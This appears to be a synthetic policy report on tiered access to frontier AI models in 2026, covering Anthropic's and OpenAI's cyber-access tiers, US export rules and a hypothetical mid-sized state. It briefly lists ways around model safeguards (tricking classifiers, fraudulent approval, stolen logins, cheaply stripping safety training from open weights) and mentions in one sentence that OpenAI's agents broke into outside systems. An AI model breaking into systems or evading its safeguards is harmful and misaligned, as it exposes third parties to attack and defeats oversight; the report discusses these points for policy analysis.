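# Tiered access to frontier AI for states and developers, and what conditional offers signal

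## What is offered, to whom, and on what conditions

Tiered access is the practice of releasing an AI model to different users at different times and on different terms. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. The provider, either the company that built the model or a government, controls access and offers it to recipients, which are states, companies and institutes. An access tier is a group of recipients that get the same capabilities at the same time and on the same conditions.

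Tiered access predates the current dispute over it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. Its policy director expected at the time that such models would become useful for disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, presents the 2026 restrictions as a consolidation of that approach. The main worry is now cyberattack, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic therefore limited its Mythos model to a group of partners under the name Project Glasswing. Governments have also intervened, most bluntly in June 2026, when the United States barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. A provider's trusted partners are the recipients it approves to use a restricted model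 before the general public or instead of it.

### Forms of access

The weakest form of access is ordinary use over the internet. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the user sends requests and reads the answers. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, never leave the developer. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with arms sales, where a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once it reaches the buyer, while the provider of a hosted model can still monitor it, limit it or switch it off.

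A stronger form of access lifts some of the safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards hinder legitimate security work, because an engineer testing a bank's network asks much the same questions as an attacker. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme serves vetted users who do such work. People who test models for dangerous capabilities also want the safeguards off, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious tester could use the unrestricted version for an attack.

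Pre-release access means use of a model before its public launch, usually for testing or defence. Its value depends on how many days it lasts, and people bargain over the number. A US executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Outside testers often get less time. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

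The next kind of access is the right to adapt the model, chiefly by fine-tuning, which is further training on the recipient's own data. Charnock and colleagues sort testers' access into black-box (send requests, see outputs), grey-box (see some of the internals) and white-box (see and alter everything). Most outside evaluations are still black-box, as Brundage and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels and count it as grey-box. A contract for "grey-box access" might therefore or might not include fine-tuning. The difference matters to developers because they fear theft, and even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can help an outsider work out parts of its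 hidden design.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot cut users off. The recipient needs its own hardware and usually accepts a model that lags behind the frontier. In September 2026 Mozilla put that lag at three to six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that for Chinese models it may grow to nine. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026) argues that adapting open models to national languages, law and health care delivers most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. That may well be right for a health ministry, but it is less reassuring for a cyber-defence agency, whose attackers may have the newer model.

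A recipient with enough chips can train its own model, but few have enough. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them. After Washington tightened its rules on Asian data centres that lend capacity to Chinese firms, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases.

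The strongest form of access is a vote on how models are built. The Oxford Martin School's edition of the same *Blueprint* proposes that mid-sized states, which it calls "bridge powers", share the expensive first phase of training and so gain more influence over global AI governance. Developers and leading states have little reason to offer outsiders such a vote, because it gives away some of their power along with the benefits.

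In this ordering, deeper access does not always last longer. A tester with white-box access for two weeks can see more of a frontier model than someone with open weights, but loses that access when the two weeks end, while the open weights can be kept.

### The parties

The developer, a private firm, builds the model and usually hosts it. Its growth depends on customers around the world, so every restriction costs it sales. It may still gain from a restricted tier, because a reputation as the government's trusted supplier helps it win contracts.

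A developer's home government can restrict who gets access to its models. The June order is voluntary and expressly creates no licensing requirement, but it foresees officials and developers choosing trusted partners together. By July the administration was deciding which companies got new models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC, whose report ChinaTechNews.com republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because companies may comply with requests from a government that also controls export licences and defence contracts. Washington's aims also conflict. It wants the world to buy American AI, and *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the June ban undermines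 that goal.

Allied states expect access but cannot count on it. In November 2026 nine countries (Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia) joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains, reported in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration covers the inputs to AI, and use of the models is still negotiated separately. Access is uncertain even for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested 30 models by the end of 2025. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Some partners do have leverage, such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines that print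 advanced chips, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, which manufactures the chips.

The tiers are meant to keep out rival states, which for Washington means China above all. American officials worry that Chinese firms will copy the models they can access, for instance by distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Chinese companies also offer strong open-weight models of their own, including Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national AI programme builds on.

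Rival developers compete for the same customers and deal with the same officials. RUSI's commentary warns that without a common standard, each company negotiates its terms with the government alone, from a weaker position than if the companies negotiated together.

Independent testers check what developers claim about their models. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it called "deep access", including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most testers get far less. OpenAI made the agreement after its agents had broken into outside systems, and under a commitment to the White House, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would offer without pressure.

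### The five elements of a conditional offer

A conditional offer is a promise of access that takes effect only if the recipient does something specified. Every such offer has something offered, a condition, a way to check that the condition is met, a timing and a right to withdraw, even if the provider leaves some of these unstated.

The good that a recipient gets need not be a model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis, 2025) distinguishes between sharing development resources such as chips and training, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Each suits a different recipient. A state can spend money as it likes, but money does not meet its wish to build AI itself, and access to someone else's system can create the dependence that the state hoped to escape.

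Some conditions require the recipient to handle the technology safely. Chicago Policy Review, for example, suggests that allies who want the better models adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, place controls on end users and limit transfers of the technology. Other conditions reach much further. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a proposal by Robert Trager and others reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have an international body certify states that meet safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest, so a state would change its domestic law to stay in the market.

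Checking whether the recipient has met the condition is partly easy with a hosted model, because the provider can read the logs. Once the recipient holds the weights, the provider needs inspectors or must take the recipient's word. The choice of checker matters as much as the method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House announced that companies behind its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. An auditor chosen and paid by the audited company offers less assurance than one appointed by the other side.

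The side that performs first carries the risk that the other won't. A deferred commitment, in which the provider promises now to deliver later, puts that risk on the recipient, who has often done its part by then. Some deadlines are also firmer than others. The accord companies agreed to have their auditors by 31 December, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Stauffacher warns that poorer countries will not accept rules on extreme AI risks in return for a "promissory note", and wants access that is funded and early.

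Once a recipient relies on promised access, the value of the promise depends on the right to withdraw that access. When the United States lifted its June ban, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The executive order does not protect trusted partners either, since its closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Chicago Policy Review recommends that Washington tell its allies in advance when it may restrict access and how they can guard against a sudden loss. So far, the published American arrangements leave withdrawal almost entirely to the provider.

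### Partnership-style and membership-style tiers

In a partnership-style tier, each recipient gets access through a separate agreement with the provider. The provider can change the terms, and the recipient has no vote on them.

A membership-style tier gives access by right to the members of a body, who share rules and duties and have some say in its decisions.

An arrangement's name is a poor guide to whether it is membership-style or partnership-style. The White House's trusted-partner programme is partnership-style, because the executive order lets officials help to choose the partners and gives the partners no vote. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* nevertheless calls a place in it "membership". The coalition of the United States and its allies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 is harder to classify. According to Fudan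 University's summary, its members would coordinate on AI risk, share supply-chain resources and tighten export controls on chips. It would be membership-style only if the allies could outvote, or at least delay, the United States on some of these matters.

### The case of Country B

In a hypothetical case, Country B is a mid-sized state with no frontier developer of its own. A foreign developer, with its home government's consent, offers B a restricted model that finds and repairs flaws in software. The offer has three stages: supervised use now, wider use after B passes a year of audits, and a seat on the governing board later.

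| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Supervised use by B's cyber agency | Wider use, for example by hospitals, banks and power companies | A seat on the body that governs the model |
| Condition | Security rules, incident reports, no passing on | A year of passed audits | Unstated |
| Check | Usage logs and supervisors | The audits | Unstated |
| Timing | Now | After one year | "Later", with no date |
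| Right to withdraw | Provider, at any time | Provider, at any time | Unstated |

The offer becomes more valuable but vaguer with each stage. B can judge the first stage within weeks, but it has only the provider's word for the third. The audits show the provider whether B has kept its side, but B has no equivalent way to check on the provider. The arrangement is partnership-style for the first two stages. The board seat would make it membership-style if it carried a real vote and if B's access no longer depended on the provider's goodwill.

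B's officials must also decide how far to rely on the model. If hospitals and power companies build their defences around it, losing access in the third year would hurt far more than a refusal today. The usual answer is to hedge by building or buying alternatives in case access ends. B might keep an open-weight model running alongside the provider's, for example, but that costs money, and the provider may read it as a lack of commitment.

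This offer, like the real ones, raises two questions. The first is whether such arrangements keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, give defenders a useful lead and win the restraint that providers ask for in return. The second is what the other side can learn from them about the provider. Some of what the provider tells B may be cheap talk, meaning statements that an insincere provider could make as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that a sincere party finds worthwhile and an insincere one usually does not. B's government, and the rival states and developers that watch how the provider treats B, have to work out which of the three stages, if any, are costly signals.

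## How developers choose who gets a restricted model

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe it as offering capabilities through controlled interfaces, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer must still decide who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a scheme for making that decision in cybersecurity.

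### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that could use it, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access because they build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them itself, although maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. The partners searched their own and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model.

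Anthropic reasoned that attackers would soon have similar models, so defenders should search for flaws first. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programmer Simon Willison accepted this argument on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

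Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic said it looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours companies whose software many others rely on, which makes sense if the aim is to fix the most widely shared flaws. A regional hospital that runs such software would rarely qualify, and it benefits only when its supplier issues a fix and the hospital installs it.

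Ten days later, a US directive led Anthropic to pause its newest models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Glasswing continued after the pause, but since 6 October Anthropic has been moving its members into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program, a larger scheme that security teams apply to join.

### One model in two tiers

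On 9 June Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that their November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Requests to Fable pass through classifiers, programs that flag dangerous subject matter. Fortune (2026) reported that when a request to Fable 5 fell into a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or biology, the system blocked the answer and in most cases had an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, reply instead. Anthropic relaxes the classifiers that would interrupt the work of approved Mythos users, but only in their approved field, so a security team with Mythos is still subject to the biology safeguards.

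The safeguards reduce performance only slightly in ordinary work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports only the Mythos scores, such as 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce performance there.

This design lets Anthropic promote or demote a user by changing a setting, without training a second model. It also depends heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who tricks them is in effect using Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. One week later it released Fable 5, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company was now confident in its guardrails. Part of the explanation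 may be that Fable 5's safeguards were strict at the expense of precision. They blocked even legitimate security work if an attacker could have made the same request, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that harmless requests sometimes went to the weaker model too.

In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access. A company can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. A list of flaws in one's own code is much harder to misuse. OpenAI's partners sell similar services and had announced more than 35 by September.

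### What each scheme checks and unlocks

OpenAI introduced tiers earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added levels for people willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On 11 May it announced Daybreak, a wider set of security tools that IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* described as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* then listed three levels: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August OpenAI renamed the upper two Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

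Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages describe the tiers as of late 2026. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a flaw.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity or business verification, description of the work, multi-factor login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
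| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a qualified testing team, background checks, organisation-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Stricter device controls, in-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
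| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments, and adults on a paid plan | Identity or business verification, plus a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |

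Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the tasks they allow. All three include Mythos 5.2, so a lone researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use it for defence, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI's tiers also differ in the models they cover. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on less capable models but keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's best model. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires further approval in addition to Red.

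OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much each tier unlocked in August. OpenAI sent its models advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red 95.0%. Blue raised the figure only slightly because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals OpenAI trained into it. OpenAI trained many of those refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue still helps with everyday defensive work, which these requests did not cover. Defenders had reason to want fewer restrictions, since many were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

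Companies that want Daybreak fill in a form, and an outside firm, Persona, verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility checks, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. Paying for other OpenAI products does not guarantee access. Even after approval, the extra access stays off until the customer's administrator turns it on for named users or projects.

Both companies also keep records. Anthropic stores Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and people review the cases its automated monitors flag, although some customers are exempt. Daybreak customers who want OpenAI to store nothing must obtain that separately.

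Either company can end access largely as it sees fit. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's Trusted Access contract goes further, letting it suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for the safety of its services or for its business. The customer must also cover claims by third parties harmed by misuse of the customer's login credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

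Access can also lapse for administrative reasons. If a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 seats, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back under the limit. Individual Daybreak users had to set up a physical security key by 1 October to keep their access. OpenAI will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so approved users will have to move to another model.

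### How long the head start lasts

Mythos Preview reached its partners by early April. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks later with its security functions blocked, so the partners lost their head start only over attackers who could get past the classifiers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

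OpenAI was quicker than that. In August it delayed Astra because testing had shown critical hacking abilities. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber capability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reported. That was five months after Glasswing began. Astra also came with safeguards, so an attacker who wants an unrestricted model still has to defeat the filters, get approval by fraud, steal an approved user's login or wait for an open-weight model.

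An open-weight model of equal skill would end the head start, since users could cheaply strip out its safety training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing. If open models trail by the three to six months that Mozilla estimated, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between July and October 2026, or in January 2027 if the lag is nine months. These dates are rough because hacking ability may not spread at the same pace as general ability. Once such a model was out, vetting people for a closed model of the same strength would do little to stop attacks. The repairs that defenders had already installed would keep their value, though, and small organisations outside the schemes would gain a tool for their own defence.

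### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 2 June that Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. A separate scan, in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects, allows a better check. It found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. Few of the flaws examined were false, but the model often overrated their severity, which matters to volunteers who must decide what to fix first.

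Repairs lagged far behind, and Anthropic had itself named checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained on 8 June that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints with which it can later prove what it had found, but these don't show how many flaws have since been repaired.

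OpenAI publishes figures for each step. In Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, AI models and human experts examined 41 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that by early October they had 858 findings and 263 tested patches, and that maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches, or one for every six findings. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the high-severity one that OpenAI describes in detail.

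An accepted patch still has to be installed on the machines that run the software, and delays have become more dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, so an organisation that takes weeks to install updates may be worse off for a while. Neither company has published an estimate of how many attacks its scheme prevented, and the number of repaired flaws cannot be used as one because attackers would never have found some of them.

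### Who goes without

All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are American. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At the time, Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. Both companies have widened access since, but their entry requirements favour organisations that already have a security department.

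A small testing firm without an established credential can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates and recent evidence of client work, which a specialist firm can manage. A water utility with one overworked technician would apply for Defense Access instead, which is easier to get, but the technician still needs time to read the results. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) tries to help such organisations with $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which OpenAI aims to have recipients use within six months. The support starts with American utilities, local governments and community banks. OpenAI said in September that it intended to include partner countries within weeks, but there is no separate date for poorer countries.

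Location can also count against an applicant directly. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. A well-run company could therefore be refused because of its government's powers. Anthropic is also more cautious with applicants that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police, whereas OpenAI's approved users include law enforcement and defence organisations.

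Country B's cyber agency, from the hypothetical case, would face both tests. It could apply to Anthropic as a government team, but if it belonged to B's intelligence service, as Britain's cyber agency does, it could expect a more cautious review. For the top tier, it would also need a review involving a foreign government. OpenAI accepts government applicants only if they do no offensive work, and their contractors may use the model only to support the approved mission.

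### A proposal to take the choice away from developers

Toh and Jain (2026) propose a Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model that sorts AI systems by purpose and risk. Regulators or an independent standards body would define the tiers. Tier 1, AI for Learning, covers small models for teaching that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, covers research and business use, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, whose weights stay private. Only vetted organisations may use them, for stated purposes and with full records.

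A system's tier depends on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest result sets the tier. A research assistant of moderate capability would therefore tend towards Tier 3 if it ran for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, and labelling it educational would not lower its tier.

Toh and Jain also write the rule as a limit on access, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download by anyone, and B is the widest access permitted. B falls or stays level as capability C, autonomy A or the stakes D rise, and rises or stays level as demonstrated safety S improves. The formula gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and the curves Toh and Jain draw are illustrative.

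They set a separate upper limit on capability, the Capability Boundary, where B reaches zero. They argue that nobody should build or deploy a system above it, however carefully they vet its users. The limit comes from a report by the SAFE AI Foundation, Toh's organisation, which argues that beyond some point humans cannot keep effective control. The accessibility paper does not specify that point, so a regulator could not yet apply the limit to a model. Developers' safety policies contain a similar commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind capability, but each company decides for itself whether that has happened.

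Fable 5.2 fits the proposal badly. Its capability puts it in Tier 3, because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, and good classifiers cannot move it down because the highest measure decides the tier. A strict regulator would have to withdraw it from the general public. A looser one might treat the model and its classifiers as a single, less dangerous system, but developers could then lower a model's tier by adding filters, and regulators would need a way to test those filters. Toh and Jain do not settle the question. They concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless, so their scheme would make uncontrolled frontier models rarer but would not prevent them.

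## How governments sort countries and customers

Anthropic and OpenAI vet one organisation at a time, whereas a government can sort whole countries and can stop a developer from serving a customer it has already approved. The government may do this through a published rule that buyers can apply to their own case, or by letting officials decide each case on criteria they need not disclose. The United States has tried both since January 2025.

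### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. The US Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divided countries into three groups.

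The top group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there needed no individual licence for chips. The bottom group was Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and officials would normally refuse their applications. The middle group was every other country, including Israel, India, Singapore and more than half of the EU's members, such as Poland and Portugal. A company's headquarters mattered as well as the chips' destination, so a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia counted as Chinese.

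Countries in the middle group could buy chips within limits. The rule set these limits in total processing performance, a measure of computing power on which a leading AI chip of the time scored about 15,800. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits as numbers of chips.

| Route into the middle group | Who could use it | Limit | Main condition |
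|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any single buyer | About 1,700 chips a year | A signed certificate, no licence |
| Country quota | All buyers without special status | 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027 | A licence, normally granted until the quota ran out |
| Enlarged quota | The same buyers | Up to 100,000 chips per country | Their government aligns its export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's |
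| National validated end user | An approved company, in one named country | About 40,000 chips in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Security standards and, as a rule, an agreement between the two governments |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from the top group | 7% of its AI computing power in any one country, 25% across all countries outside the top group | Security standards |

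Under national validated status, one approved company could by 2027 have held more than six times as many chips in a country as the quota allowed all unapproved buyers there combined. The approved company's chips would not have counted against that quota, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. A middle-group country that wanted a large data-centre industry therefore needed a bigger quota less than it needed an operator that Washington trusted.

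To earn that trust, operators needed data centres that met a demanding federal standard for cloud security, as confirmed by an outside assessor every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to screen their staff, report their chips to BIS twice a year and have no ties to the armed forces of countries such as China and Russia. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

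As a conditional offer, the rule was more complete than anything in the published American arrangements of 2026. A company could read what it would get, what it had to do, who would check compliance, in which quarter its limit would rise and what would make it lose its status. BIS wrote that it had set out three years of limits to give industry predictability. Officials still had some discretion to ask more of applicants in riskier countries, and national status could end if either government cancelled their agreement.

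The limits on model weights were stricter than those on chips. Exporting the weights of a covered model required a licence for every destination. Companies from the top group were exempt if they kept the weights in secure facilities outside the embargoed countries, but officials would normally refuse applications from companies in the middle group. An Indian company could therefore have bought thousands of chips but could not have expected to hold a leading American model on them. Even an approved operator could not train a covered model in a middle-group country, and it could fine-tune one using at most a quarter of the computation used in the original training.

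The rule did not restrict open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. As open models improved, the threshold would have risen without a new decision by officials. The rule also did not restrict use over the internet, so a customer in the middle group could still send requests to a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government cut off that kind of access when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

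### A rule that nobody enforces

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Donald Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule's burdensome requirements would have stifled innovation, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second objection would apply to almost any published list with a middle group, however well chosen its limits.

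The rule nevertheless remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a decision of 12 May 2026, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect. GAO also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

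Exporters had to decide for themselves which version of the rules to follow. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, who called the situation "really scary" and said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. A cautious exporter might therefore have followed quotas that its competitors ignored.

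Commerce promised a replacement in 2025. One candidate was a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The department withdrew it after about two weeks, on 13 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the draft included a demand for investments from foreign companies and that officials were still working on new rules.

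### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The Clinton administration had sorted countries in a similar way thirty years earlier. In late 1995 it announced a four-tier system for exports of high-performance computers, which took effect the following January, according to the General Accounting Office's (GAO) *Export Controls* (1998). The system measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gives the levels above which an exporter needed a licence.

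| Tier | Countries | January 1996 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 MTOPS | 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, later 52, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
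| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and others | Exports essentially prohibited | Exports essentially prohibited |

Presidents revised the controls five times between 1993 and August 2000. In January 2002 the tier 3 threshold rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). For a civilian buyer in China, the threshold had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

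The White House justified the increases by pointing to rapid technical change and to machines that buyers could get elsewhere. GAO doubted this from the start. Its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The government had therefore loosened the controls before foreign competition required it. In 2000, GAO's testimony on its *Export Controls* work identified a more basic problem. The executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests the thresholds protected, so nobody could tell whether a given threshold was too high or too low.

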